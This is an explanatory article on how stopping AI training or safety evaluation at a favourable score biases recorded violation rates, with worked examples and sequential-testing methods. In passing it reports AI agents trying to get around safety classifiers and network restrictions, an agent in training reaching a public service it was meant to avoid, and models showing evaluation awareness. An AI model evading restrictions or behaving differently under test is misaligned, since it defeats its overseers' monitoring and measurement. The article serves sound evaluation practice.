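# Bias from stopping training or evaluation on a safety measure

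## What it means to stop on a safety measure

Bias from stopping on a safety measure is a statistical distortion that arises when the result of a safety test also determines whether more results are collected. Medical statisticians know the problem from clinical trials. Catalog of Bias' *Early Stopping Bias* defines it as a distortion of estimated treatment effects in trials that end early after an interim analysis, which is a look at the data before the planned end. AI developers face the same problem when they use a safety score to decide when to end a test or training run, or which model to release.

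Suppose a team is training a chat model to refuse harmful requests. Every 100 training steps, the team saves a copy of the model, sends it 500 harmful requests and records the percentage of unsafe answers. The team has agreed to stop training the first time this percentage falls below 2%. The results are 6.2%, 4.8%, 3.4%, 3.0%, 2.6% and then 1.8%, which is 9 unsafe answers in 500. The team stops training and publishes the 1.8% result.

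Suppose the sixth copy's true rate of unsafe answers to requests of this kind is 2.4%. A test of 500 requests would then produce 12 unsafe answers on average, and 9 or fewer about one time in four. The sixth score became the last one because it was low. If the test had produced 12 unsafe answers, the team would have kept training and added more scores after it.

A safety measure is a number meant to track how safely a model behaves. The team's measure, which will be the example throughout, is a violation rate, the share of test prompts on which the model behaves unsafely, so lower is better. The 2.4% is the true rate, the violation rate the model would show over unlimited prompts of the kind in the test. The 1.8% is a reading, one measured value equal to the true rate plus chance error. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) makes the same distinction between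 an expected unsafe rate over a whole distribution of harmful requests and an estimate from a finite number of prompts, with several sampled responses to each.

A true rate depends on the kind of prompt and the way responses are judged, as well as on the model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points to an earlier experiment in which the misalignment rate was 20% on eight questions picked afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour, but 6% on the 48 questions that the experimenters had registered beforehand. A model may also work through a harmful request in its written reasoning and then refuse in its final answer, so *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* applies its automated judge to the answer alone, to the reasoning and the answer separately, and to the whole response at once. A missing answer does not count as a successful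 refusal.

Each saved copy is a checkpoint (some developers say snapshot), and the six readings together are the recorded trajectory, which runs from the first checkpoint tested to the last. The stopping rule is whatever decides when testing or training ends. It can be unwritten and inexact, as when a team stops once the curve looks good enough. Censoring means not observing what would have happened after the end, here the readings at step 700 and beyond. A run that ends because the computing budget has run out is also censored, but its timing is unrelated to the scores. Catalog of Bias makes the same distinction, describing bias as unlikely in trials that stop because they lose their funding or recruit too slowly. The team in the example stopped because of a score, so the censoring is informative, meaning that its timing is related to the unobserved values.

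### Where results can decide the stop

Optional stopping means deciding when to stop based on the results so far. Within a single evaluation, those results are the answers to individual prompts. A tester who watches the answers arrive and ends the test while the safety score looks good is stopping optionally, and leaves out prompts that could have worsened the score.

A better reason to end an evaluation early is that its estimate is already precise enough, whether the score is good or bad. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, software from the UK AI Security Institute that applies this rule. It tracks a credible interval, the range that contains the true value with a stated probability given the data and prior assumptions, and stops sampling when the interval is narrower than a preset width. In nine validation settings, the rule would have cut the planned trials by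 57% to 97%, and the shortened scores differed from the full ones by 0.006 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Even this rule depends partly on the score. Scores near 0 or 1 vary less, so their intervals narrow sooner, and a test that happens to start with a long run of safe answers will tend to end early. Pilditch warns about ending a test before rare events can appear. When the estimated rate falls below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the threshold, so sampling continues for longer. None of the nine settings scored low enough to trigger this safeguard, and he tests it separately.

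In a training run, the results are measurements from successive checkpoints, as in the opening case. Stopping leaves the rest of the run out of the data.

A team can also repeat whole training runs, changing the data or the random seed (the number that fixes the chance choices in training) each time, and stop when one version passes the safety test. It never sees how later runs would have done, and it may leave the earlier failures out of its published account. Testing of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was somewhat similar, though it involved variants of a model instead of full training runs. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant with its system-level biological classifiers switched off rarely refused requests on a test of screening evasion. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Variants with full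 production safeguards had refused throughout. The perfect score is an improvement on that test, but OpenAI supplied the updated variant after learning how the earlier one had done on it, so the score alone does not establish how far the repair extends to other requests.

Release is the last stage at which a safety result can affect what anyone sees. In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorization, its head of safety systems told CBS News in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. A chart of safety scores for released models leaves out any model that its developer holds back, and the public never learns how that model would have behaved in ordinary use.

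Stopping decisions at all four levels can affect a single published figure. For example, developers may have made three attempts at training, stopped the third at a checkpoint that scored well, ended the test at a prompt where the score looked favorable, and made the model's release depend on the result.

### Chance error, real change and the gap between measure and safety

Chance error comes from testing a limited number of prompts and sampling a limited number of answers. For a true rate p and n independent prompts, the standard error, which is the typical size of this error, is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. With a true rate of 2.4% and 500 prompts, it is about 0.7 percentage points, so the drop from 2.6% to 1.8% at the end of the example could be chance alone. Quadrupling the number of prompts halves the standard error. Asking the same 500 prompts four times helps less, because answers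 to the same prompt resemble each other.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) is a set of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good outputs. Its measure is accuracy, so higher is better, but the arithmetic is the same. It reports that peak scores from a small test set fell by 7 to 11 points on 500 samples, and the passage uses 36 questions as its example. At an accuracy of 30%, the formula gives a standard error of 7.6 points for 36 questions and 2 points for 500, so a drop of that size is unsurprising when the peak is the highest of several scores from so few questions.

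When the behaviour is rare, the error is different, because a test can easily show no violations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that, during internal use, fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions involved attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or rarer attempts to reach a service illegitimately. At a rate of exactly 0.01%, a test of 500 prompts would show no violations about 95% of the time.

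Real change means that the true rate moves during training. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned models on insecure computer code, which can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They compared each model with a matching model trained on secure code and tested about eight checkpoints over 40 steps. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the difference in alignment stayed near zero until step 8 and then worsened sharply. By step 8 the model had already learned 93% of the coding task. A developer who had ended that run at step 8 would have had a good model and a record with no sign that alignment would worsen a few steps later.

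Some researchers continue training past the usual endpoint to see such change. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), which studies how harmless-looking fine-tuning can damage safety, extends selected runs to 1,000 steps to test whether the damage persists. It keeps these runs separate from its main comparison.

A gap remains between a measure and the safety it stands for even when the measurement is exact and the model has stopped changing. One of the two measures in *Safety Offset Learning* counts a response as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry". A response that apologises and then helps would pass, which is a good reason for the study to also report harmfulness grades from 1 to 5 given by a judge model. Broader gaps are harder to see. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described failures during internal use of a long-running model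 that the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's system card as reporting that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, a low violation rate may describe only its behaviour under test.

These errors need different remedies. Testing on more prompts reduces only chance error. Training past the stopping point reveals real change. Only a different kind of evidence, such as new tests or monitoring in use, can help assess the gap. Stopping at a favourable reading tends to keep chance errors that made the result look better, and it prevents the team from seeing later change. It also gives the team less reason to keep testing for a gap, because the model has already met the safety limit.

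### Which quantity the reader wants

Whether the record in the opening case is biased depends on the question it is used to answer. A customer or a regulator will usually want the released checkpoint's true rate. The final reading of 1.8% may understate that rate, because the team would not have stopped on a high reading. The checkpoint still exists, so the team can correct this fairly easily by testing it again on fresh prompts and reporting the new result, whatever it is.

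A researcher may want to know the violation rate at each training step under this recipe, averaged over many runs with the same data and settings but different seeds. Retesting the sixth checkpoint barely helps with this, because the record covers only one run and stops at step 600. A test large enough to eliminate chance error would give the released checkpoint's rate exactly, but the rates at later steps would still be missing. Whether the stop causes a problem can therefore depend on which quantity the researcher wants to estimate.

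Someone planning the next run may care most about how long it took to reach the limit. The first reading under 2% came at step 600, but the true rate was still 2.4% then, so it must have fallen under 2% later, if it did at all. Frequent testing makes it more likely that the limit will seem to be reached too early, because every test is another chance for a reading that is low by chance.

Schreiber and Goldstein's "safe step" is another such quantity. They define it as the latest checkpoint at which the model trained on insecure code shows no statistically significant loss of alignment compared with its twin. For Qwen3-235B it fell at step 24 with one seed and at step 12 with another, so a single run is a poor guide to where it falls for a given training recipe. The safe step also depends on the size of the test, because a smaller test would miss small losses and could put the step later even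 if the model were the same. But they searched for the step after training had finished, so their record still includes the deterioration that followed.

Developers sometimes want more than one of these quantities. Anthropic says that it generally tests several snapshots during training for dangerous capabilities, and bases its final determination on both the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. A fresh test of the release candidate would correct the first input but not any distortion in the trend. It helps when evaluators state which quantity they are estimating, as Pilditch does for optstop. For yes-or-no scores, optstop estimates the average probability of success across the population of items, and for graded scores it estimates the most common grade.

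### A good decision and a biased record

Stopping on a safety measure can still be the right decision. In the DeepSeek run, ending at step 8 would have avoided the misalignment with a small loss of coding skill, while training on to get a complete curve would have produced a worse model. Broader stops can be just as sensible, and a developer doesn't need an unbiased estimate of a violation rate to justify one. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for deployment while the company strengthened its research environments and monitoring. The company also kept its largest planned run on hold.

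Problems arise when someone reads the record as if the stopping point had been fixed in advance. The usual 95% interval around the final reading, about 0.6% to 3.0%, is calculated as if the team would have reported the sixth checkpoint whatever the test showed. Lucky and unlucky errors at step 600 would then balance over many repetitions. But under the team's actual rule, an unlucky test at step 600 leads to more training, and the final figure comes from a different checkpoint. The size of the resulting distortion depends on the noise and on how often the team tests.

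The bias can also lead to a worse decision if the 2% limit is a real requirement and not just a convenient place to stop. The team meant to release a model with a true rate under 2%, but its model's true rate is 2.4%. Ending training may still have been right, but the team should not have treated the reading that ended it as proof of compliance. Sequential tests are designed to check compliance when the rate is measured repeatedly.

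Stopping on a bad result biases the record the other way. If the team also ended any run at the first reading above 8%, a checkpoint with a true rate of 7% could end its run through an unlucky test, and final readings from such runs would on average be too high. Catalog of Bias gives the example of the Women's Health Initiative, which stopped its trial of combined hormone therapy in 2002 after an interim review found more breast cancer and no cardiovascular benefit. The example is imperfect because later reviews revised the trial's conclusions largely for reasons that had little to do with luck at the moment of stopping. Many participants had started treatment more than ten years after menopause, and the particular formulation mattered. The entry's general warning is more relevant here, that a stop for harm can overstate the risk when few adverse events have occurred.

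AI training runs can also stop on a safety measure. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that on 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent in training reached a public chatbot although it was supposed to work offline. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI ended the run about two and a half hours later. Estimating incidents per hour of training from that run alone would tend to give too high a figure, because the run ended in response to an incident.

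There is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel across a developer's records. A bad score usually leads to an investigation and another test, as it did at SecureBio, so a score that was bad by chance has a fair chance of being corrected. Testing ends after a good score, so if that score was due to luck, it stays in the records uncorrected.

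## How a favourable stop distorts the recorded trajectory

This distortion is easiest to calculate for a model whose true rate never changes, because any change in its recorded rate is then due to chance. Suppose the true rate stays at 10% throughout training. The developers test each checkpoint on 100 fresh prompts and stop at the first result of 5% or less, or after 20 tests if no result is that low.

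The number of violations in one test follows the binomial distribution, which applies when every prompt has the same independent chance of producing a violation. The probability of exactly k violations is

C(100, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(100 − k)

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k prompts out of 100. A test passes if it produces five violations or fewer.

| Violations (k) | Probability | k × probability |
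|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0339 | 0.1693 |
| 4 | 0.0159 | 0.0635 |
| 3 | 0.0059 | 0.0177 |
| 2 | 0.0016 | 0.0032 |
| 1 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| 0 | 0.00003 | 0 |
| Total | 0.0576 | 0.2540 |

Each test therefore passes with probability 0.0576, or about once in 17 tries. The chance that all 20 tests fail is (1 − 0.0576)^20, or 0.31, so 69% of such runs pass within 20 tests. More than half pass by the twelfth test.

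The last column gives the average passing reading. Dividing 0.2540 by 0.0576 gives 4.4 violations, or 4.4%. A test produces 10 violations on average, and passing tests contribute 0.254 of them. Dividing the remaining 9.746 by the 0.942 probability of failing gives an average failing reading of 10.3%.

So the final reading is less than half the true rate. It is also far below the readings before it, which creates a second distortion when a researcher aligns many stopped runs by their stopping points. The average reading is 10.3% at each of the three checkpoints before the stop and 4.4% at the stop. The chart looks as though something late in training suddenly made the models safer, and a researcher could waste a lot of time looking for the cause.

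The drop comes from lining up the runs by their stopping points, since each run stopped because its reading was low. If the researcher instead lines them up by checkpoint number and averages the runs still being tested, the average is 10% at every checkpoint and the drop disappears, though averaging runs of unequal length has its own problems.

### Retesting the stopped model

If the developers test the stopped checkpoint again on 100 fresh prompts, the new reading will average 10%, and about 96% of the time it will be higher than the reading that ended training. This is regression to the mean: a measurement selected for being extreme tends to be followed by a less extreme one of the same thing. The model has not changed between the tests. Training stopped because the first reading was low, which made a downward error in that reading more likely, and the selection has no effect on the error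 in the second.

In this example, the reading returns all the way to 10% because every checkpoint has the same true rate. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* uses the same simple case, two independent draws from one distribution, before covering the more common case of a partial return. A low reading from a real model is usually some evidence that the model is safer than average and some evidence of luck.

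The correlation between two tests of the same checkpoint determines how far the reading returns. Suppose a developer's checkpoints have true rates spread around 10% with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The chance error of a 100-prompt test is also about 3 points at this rate, so real differences account for half the variance in the readings and the correlation is 0.5. After a reading of 4%, the expected retest is roughly

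10% + 0.5 × (4% − 10%) = 7%.

*Imprecision Can Promote Illusions of Understanding* uses Francis Galton's example of parents' and children's heights, with a correlation of 0.5. Parents one standard deviation above the mean height have children who are, on average, half a standard deviation above it.

Regression to the mean doesn't cause anything, however. *Scientific Misunderstanding* objects to using it to explain change in an individual case, since the expected change depends on the group in which the analyst places the individual. Likewise, a developer who compares the 4% checkpoint with past models averaging 10% will expect a retest of 7%, while one who compares it with models averaging 6% will expect a lower result. The formula describes a group average, and only a retest can show how lucky a particular reading was.

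Published retests tend to move in the expected direction. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) reports that the peak scores of one search agent checkpoint fell from 66.7% and 41.7% on two sets of about 36 questions to 55.6% and 35.0% on sets of 500. Regression to the mean may not explain the whole fall. The test set-up also matters, since a second 500-question evaluation of the same model averaged 23.1% overall, compared with 30.8% in the first, a difference Verma leaves unresolved.

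Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, isolated the effect more directly by reanalysing a benchmark that runs coding agents with and without "skills" (folders of instructions and scripts). The benchmark usually runs each condition no more than three times. They considered a strategy that uses an agent's score without skills to decide whether to load them. In the existing logs, this strategy seemed to gain 2 to 3 points. They then shuffled the labels of the two conditions, so that skills could make no difference, and the strategy still seemed to gain 4 to 7 points. This happened because the score used to make the decision also counted towards the result, so a lucky score affected both. They found no statistically significant gain when they measured the result on runs that were not used to make the decision.

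Catalog of Bias describes a trial of rhAPC, a drug for severe sepsis, which investigators stopped early in 2001 because interim results suggested that it reduced deaths. A later trial failed to confirm the benefit, but doctors were still advised to use the drug for several years before it left the market in 2010–11. The case shows how long a favourable final reading can influence decisions, although one pair of trials can't show how much of the first result was luck.

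A lucky reading can also make the next result look worse than it is. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) improved the code and prompts around a fixed model through repeated edits, and rejected an edit if the average score fell by more than 0.02. They measured the system again after every accepted edit and used the new score for the next comparison. If they had instead used the score that got the previous edit accepted, a harmless edit could easily have looked damaging.

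### A model that really improves

A flat true rate is an extreme case. Usually, something has improved by the time developers stop a training run. Suppose the true rate is 12% at the first checkpoint and falls by half a percentage point at each later one, reaching 5% at checkpoint 15. The developers again test each checkpoint on 100 fresh prompts and stop at the first reading of 5% or less.

The chance of passing now rises from test to test. It is 1.5% at the first checkpoint, 5.8% at the fifth, where the true rate is 10%, and 18% at the ninth, where the true rate is 8%. Multiplying each chance by the probability that the run reaches that checkpoint gives the distribution of stopping points. The median run stops at checkpoint 9. About 95% of runs stop before checkpoint 15, while the true rate is still above the limit.

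A developer who assumes the model became safe enough at its first pass will therefore usually date the change too early, by six checkpoints in the middle run.

The average final reading is 4.2%, but the average true rate at the stop is 7.9%. The recorded trajectory falls by nearly 8 points from the first test to the last, and about half of that fall is real. Between the last two readings, the recorded average falls by about 5 points, although the true rate falls by only half a point at each checkpoint. Someone fitting a curve to these records would wrongly conclude that progress speeds up sharply near the end.

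This mixture is harder to notice than the flat case, because a retest would support the developers' view that the training worked, though not that it had finished. The stopped checkpoint would average 7.9% on fresh prompts, well below the 12% at which training began but still well above the limit.

### Relapses after the stop

If the developers of the unchanging model had tested one more checkpoint, the expected reading would have been 10%. They might have thought that the model had relapsed, but the rise would again have been regression to the mean. A model can also actually get worse after the stopping point, as DeepSeek-V3.1 did after step 8 of its insecure-code run. A record that ends at the stopping point omits both kinds of rise.

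*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* gives a complete record of a relapse in OLMo 3, an open model, by testing its released checkpoints on 1,200 harmful requests. The base model's violation rate was 35.4%. It fell to 4.8% after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, then rose to 8.9% after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and to 9.8% after reinforcement learning. A developer with a 5% limit who stopped at the first checkpoint that met it would have recorded only the fall from 35.4% to 4.8%. If the developer planned to add reinforcement learning later, they would have had no warning from that record that the rate might rise again.

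Chance is unlikely to explain the rise, since the final rate is 5 points above the 4.8% reading, which has a standard error of about 0.6 points. But the later stages used different data and objectives, so their results do not show what more supervised fine-tuning would have done. The pattern also depends on the test. On a second set of harmful requests, the rates after the three stages were 3.0%, 5.3% and 3.9%, so the last stage reversed some of the earlier increase.

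### What makes the error larger or smaller

The table repeats the calculation for several test sizes and true rates, always with a limit of 5% and fresh prompts.

| True rate | Prompts per test | Chance that one test passes | Runs that pass within 20 tests | Average passing reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 39% | over 99% | 3.4% |
| 10% | 100 | 5.8% | 69% | 4.4% |
| 10% | 200 | 0.8% | 15% | 4.7% |
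| 10% | 400 | 0.02% | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| 7% | 100 | 29% | over 99% | 4.1% |
| 15% | 100 | 0.16% | 3% | 4.7% |

Larger tests make false passes much rarer. With 400 prompts, a model whose violation rate stays at 10% passes within 20 tests in about one run in 240. But when a false pass does occur, the recorded rate is barely more accurate than in a smaller test, because the model still has to score 5% or less to pass. Catalog of Bias reports a related pattern in medicine, where trials stopped early for benefit exaggerated that benefit most often when few patients had had the outcome under study, especially fewer than 200. By comparison, a passing test in the 100-prompt example contains four or five violations.

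The further a model's true rate is above the limit, the less often it passes and the more its passing reading understates the true rate. A 7% model passes easily, with a reading about 3 points too low. A 15% model rarely passes, but when it does, its reading is more than 10 points too low. Tightening the limit has a similar effect. With a limit of 3%, only 15% of runs of a model whose true rate stays at 10% pass within 20 tests, but their passing readings average 2.7%. *Covariate Adjustment in Bayesian Adaptive Randomized Controlled Trials* (2022) cites Walter and colleagues (2019) for the same finding in clinical trials, that stricter stopping thresholds carry a greater risk of overestimation when a trial does meet them. A strict limit is still worth having because it lets through fewer bad models, but it doesn't make the passing reading more accurate.

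The share of the 10% model's runs that pass rises from 26% after five tests to 45% after ten, 69% after twenty and 95% after fifty. The average passing reading is 4.4% regardless of the number of tests, so frequent testing makes false passes more common but no further from the true rate on average. In the improving model, frequent testing also makes runs stop earlier. If the developers test only checkpoints 1, 6, 11 and 16, the share of runs that stop before the true rate has reached 5% falls from 95% to 36%.

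All these figures assume new prompts at each checkpoint. Many teams reuse the same prompts, which makes successive errors correlated, because a set that is easy for the model is easy every time. Suppose the unchanging model violates half the time on a fifth of all prompts and never on the rest, so its true rate is still 10%. The correlation between two readings on the same 100 prompts is then 0.44, and 43% of runs pass within 20 tests, compared with 69% when the prompts are new each time.

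The false passes here are harder to detect because the runs that pass tend to be those whose prompt set contains few weak spots. If the developers retest the stopped checkpoint on the same prompts, the reading averages 8.5%, which is still too favourable. In the limiting case, where the model gives the same answers every time, only 5.8% of runs would pass, all at the first test, and every retest on those prompts would give the same result.

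Real systems lie in between. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* ran the supervised OLMo 3 checkpoint twice on the same 1,200 requests, with settings that should always choose the most likely next word. The readings were 4.8% and 5.4%, and only 55% of the responses were identical. With a 5% limit, one run would have passed and the other failed.

The model also fluctuates between checkpoints. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, found that a small language model's accuracy on a fixed science benchmark varied over a range of 1.7 points across its final 30 checkpoints. A favourable fluctuation of this sort can trigger a stop as easily as a lucky test result can. Unlike a lucky result, it survives a retest, because it is in the saved checkpoint's weights. It would mislead someone who took the stopped checkpoint as typical of that stage of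 training.

### Stopping at the first alarming reading

Developers also stop runs that appear to be going wrong, which distorts the record in the same way but in the opposite direction. Suppose the team with the unchanging 10% model stops at the first reading of 15% or more. Each test has a 0.073 probability of triggering a stop, and 78% of runs stop within 20 tests. The readings that trigger a stop average 16.1%, while the readings before them average 9.5%. When a researcher aligns these runs by stopping point, the model appears to deteriorate suddenly.

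If the team uses both rules at once, 42% of runs end within 20 tests as successes averaging 4.4%, and 52% end as alarms averaging 16.1%. The other 6% are still going. A reader shown one success and one alarm would probably look for something the developers had done differently, even though they had done the same thing in both runs.

Two published training runs show what stopping at an early alarm might miss. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* reports violation rates of 18.3%, 21.4%, 19.7%, 17.6% and 16.3% at successive checkpoints of an exploratory run without a safety prompt. An alarm set at 20% would have ended the run at the second checkpoint, before the three lower readings. *SafeBranch* (2026), a study of safety training for agents that act in simulated homes, describes a run in which the safety score dipped at step 70 and peaked at step 90. A rule that stopped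 at the first decline would have missed the best checkpoint. However, the run used one training seed and a 32-task test, on which each task is worth about 3 points, so the dip and the later peak could both be partly chance.

An alarm usually leads to a repair, and regression to the mean can also make an ineffective repair look successful. Suppose the team changes the training data after a reading of 16% and tests again. If the change did nothing, the new reading will still average 10%, and the team will seem to have removed more than a third of the violations. *Regression toward the mean* describes the same mistake in medical rehabilitation, where evaluators credit a programme with recoveries that would have appeared in the measurements anyway. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* recommends comparing the result with a group that did not receive the treatment,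 or with a period before anyone did. The AI team can make an easier comparison by testing the unrepaired checkpoint again on the same day. If that also reads about 10%, the repair had no measurable effect.

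## Testing a safety limit while results are still arriving

In the examples so far, developers gave each checkpoint a test of fixed size, and false passes came from testing many checkpoints. The same problem can arise within a single test of one model.

Suppose a team wants to show that a model's violation rate is under 5%. It accepts at most a 5% chance of a false pass, which means passing a model whose rate is 5% or more. One suitable test uses 59 prompts and passes the model only if there are no violations. A model with a rate of exactly 5% then passes with probability 0.95^59, or 4.8%. Tests that allow one violation in 93 prompts or two in 124 are about as strict.

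The team runs the 59-prompt test and sees one violation. It then adds 34 prompts and applies the 93-prompt test to the total, and it extends the test again if there is a second violation. The table shows how these extensions bias the result for a model whose violation rate is exactly 5%.

| Prompts so far | Violations allowed | False-pass chance as a single planned test | False-pass chance by this look |
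|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 93 | 1 | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| 124 | 2 | 5.0% | 9.3% |
| 153 | 3 | 4.9% | 10.6% |
| 181 | 4 | 4.9% | 11.7% |

Each row is a sound test if the team commits to it beforehand. But if the team runs all five and accepts a model that passes any of them, bad models pass at more than twice the stated error rate.

Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969) calculated the chance of at least one false positive when a two-sided 5% test is repeated at equally spaced looks at accumulating, normally distributed data. It is about 14% with five looks and 19% with ten. With separate tests on fresh data, it would be 23% for five tests and 40% for ten. Repeated looks raise the error less because each look includes all the earlier results, so the looks tend to agree. But the error keeps growing with the number of looks. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing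 of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, cite the standard result that someone who keeps checking an ordinary p-value will eventually reject a true hypothesis with probability one.

### Wald's test

In 1945 Abraham Wald published a solution, the sequential probability ratio test. The team chooses two violation rates, for example 5% as unacceptable and 1% as good. After each answer it calculates how many times more probable the answers so far would be at 1% than at 5%. A safe answer multiplies this ratio by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042. A violation multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2.

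The team also chooses α, the probability of passing a model with a 5% violation rate, and β, the probability of failing a model with a 1% violation rate. It passes the model when the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α and fails it when the ratio drops to β/(1 − α). If α is 5% and β is 10%, these limits are 18 and 0.105. A model then passes after 71 answers if it has no violations, and fails if it has a second violation within the first 25 answers.

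When the true rate is 1%, Wald's test takes about 100 prompts on average, while a fixed test with the same two error rates needs 153. Wald's test takes longest when the model's true rate is between the two rates it is designed to tell apart. It has no maximum length, so in practice a team also needs a rule for when to give up.

The limits are approximate because the ratio moves in jumps and can overshoot them. Raising the upper limit from 18 to 1/α, which is 20 here, guarantees a false-pass rate of at most 5%.

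### Boundaries for planned looks

Wald's test suits results that arrive one at a time. Many evaluations produce results in batches, as clinical trials do, and trial statisticians developed group-sequential designs for this case. These designs allow a planned number of looks at the data and apply a stricter threshold at each look than an ordinary test would, so that the total error stays at 5%.

Stuart Pocock's design (1977) applies the same cut-off at every look. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's design (1979) uses a very strict cut-off at first and relaxes it later. These are the p-values each design requires for stopping, with five equally spaced looks and a two-sided 5% test.

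| Look | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 0.84% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 4.1% |

Pocock's design makes it easier to stop early, but a team that reaches the last look needs much stronger evidence than if it had looked only once. The O'Brien–Fleming design almost never stops early, so it requires only slightly stronger evidence at the last look than a single test would. It seems the better choice for a safety limit, since passes based on few prompts tend to overstate safety the most.

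Both designs require the team to fix the number and spacing of the looks in advance. Gordon Lan and David DeMets removed much of this restriction in 1983. In their method, the team instead fixes a spending function, which sets how much of the 5% it may have used by the time it has tested a given share of the planned prompts. It can then choose when to look as the test proceeds.

Suppose the team plans 300 prompts and spends its false-pass budget in proportion to the number tested. If a manager asks for a result after 120 prompts, the team may have spent up to 2% by then. A model with a true violation rate of exactly 5% has a 1.6% chance of at most one violation in 120 prompts and a 5.8% chance of at most two, so the team can pass the model only if it has at most one. If testing continues to 300 prompts, the team can pass it with up to eight violations. The total false-pass probability across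 both checks is then 4.4%.

The timing of the looks still can't depend on the results. A team that adds a look because the running rate has just dropped is again choosing lucky moments to test. A team also can't finish with nine violations, add another 100 prompts and test again under the same plan.

### An e-process built by hand

An e-process is a running score of the evidence against a hypothesis, and the score stays valid no matter how the team decides when to stop. The ratio in Wald's test is an example, and building an e-process takes only multiplication.

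The score starts at 1. Each safe answer multiplies it by 0.99/0.95, and each violation multiplies it by 0.2. If the score ever reaches 20, the team rejects the hypothesis that the violation rate is 5% or more and passes the model.

To see why this works, suppose the true rate is p. The average multiplier for the next answer is

(1 − p) × 0.99/0.95 + p × 0.2 = 1.0421 − 0.8421p.

This is exactly 1 at a rate of 5% and 0.975 at 8%. So if the hypothesis is true, the expected score after the next answer is never higher than the current score, whatever the earlier answers were. The expected score is therefore at most 1 whenever the team stops, provided it bases the decision to stop only on the answers it has already seen.

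A bad model has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching a score of 20, because a higher chance would give a team that stopped at 20 an expected score above 1, which is impossible. The chance of a false pass is therefore at most 5%, even if the team checks the score after every answer and sets no end date. This result is called Ville's inequality. Statisticians often describe the score as a gambler's money in a game that is fair at a 5% rate and unfavourable above it. The gambler cannot expect a profit, whatever rule they use to decide when to leave.

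The guarantee has a price in prompts.

| Violations seen | Answers needed by the score | Prompts in a fixed test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73 | 59 |
| 1 | 113 | 93 |
| 2 | 153 | 124 |
| 3 | 193 | 153 |
| 4 | 233 | 181 |

With the score, a model with no violations passes after 73 answers instead of 59, and each violation requires about 39 more safe answers. But the fixed column is valid only if the team chooses one row before testing. With the score, the team can extend the test as often as it likes. It can also stop when the money runs out and resume a month later, provided the model is the same.

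The team must choose the multipliers for an answer before seeing it. The pair used here is a bet that the true rate is 1%, and it works badly if the true rate is far from that. The score tends to grow only if the true rate is below about 2.5%, so a model at 3% will usually fail to reach 20 even though it meets the limit. If the team bets on 3% instead, the score for a model at 3% grows but takes around 600 answers to reach 20, and a model with no failures needs 144. A team with no idea of the rate can re-estimate it from the earlier answers before each new one, and the false-pass guarantee still holds. In their experiments, Zhou and colleagues found that scores with estimated rates generally detected failures more often than scores with a fixed bet.

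A score may be low only because the test has been too short or the bet was poor, so a low score doesn't show that a model is unsafe. To establish a failure, the team needs a second score against the opposite hypothesis, that the rate is 5% or less.

### Confidence sequences

A pass or fail result doesn't show how far the model is from the limit. An ordinary 95% confidence interval gives a range for the true rate, but its 95% coverage is guaranteed only for a sample size chosen in advance. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each answer, with at least a 95% probability that all of them contain the true rate. The team can therefore stop after any answer, and the probability that its final interval contains the true rate is still at least 95%.

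Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives a simple construction. It starts from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the error of an average of values between 0 and 1. For a fixed number of prompts n and an error probability δ, the half-width of the interval is

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n).

At 1,000 prompts and 95% confidence, this is 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points either way. For a confidence sequence, the team divides the 5% among all possible sample sizes and gives size n the share

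δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²).

These shares add up to δ over all n. By the union bound, the chance that at least one interval misses is no larger than the sum of their individual chances of missing, so it is at most 5%. Replacing δ with δₙ in the formula gives a half-width of 0.095 at 1,000 prompts, more than double that of the fixed interval.

That is wide for a safety limit. With this sequence, even a model with no failures would need about 4,170 prompts before the whole interval fell below 5%. The interval is wide partly because the error is divided among sample sizes, and partly because Hoeffding's inequality allows for results that vary as much as coin flips, while results with a failure rate near zero vary far less.

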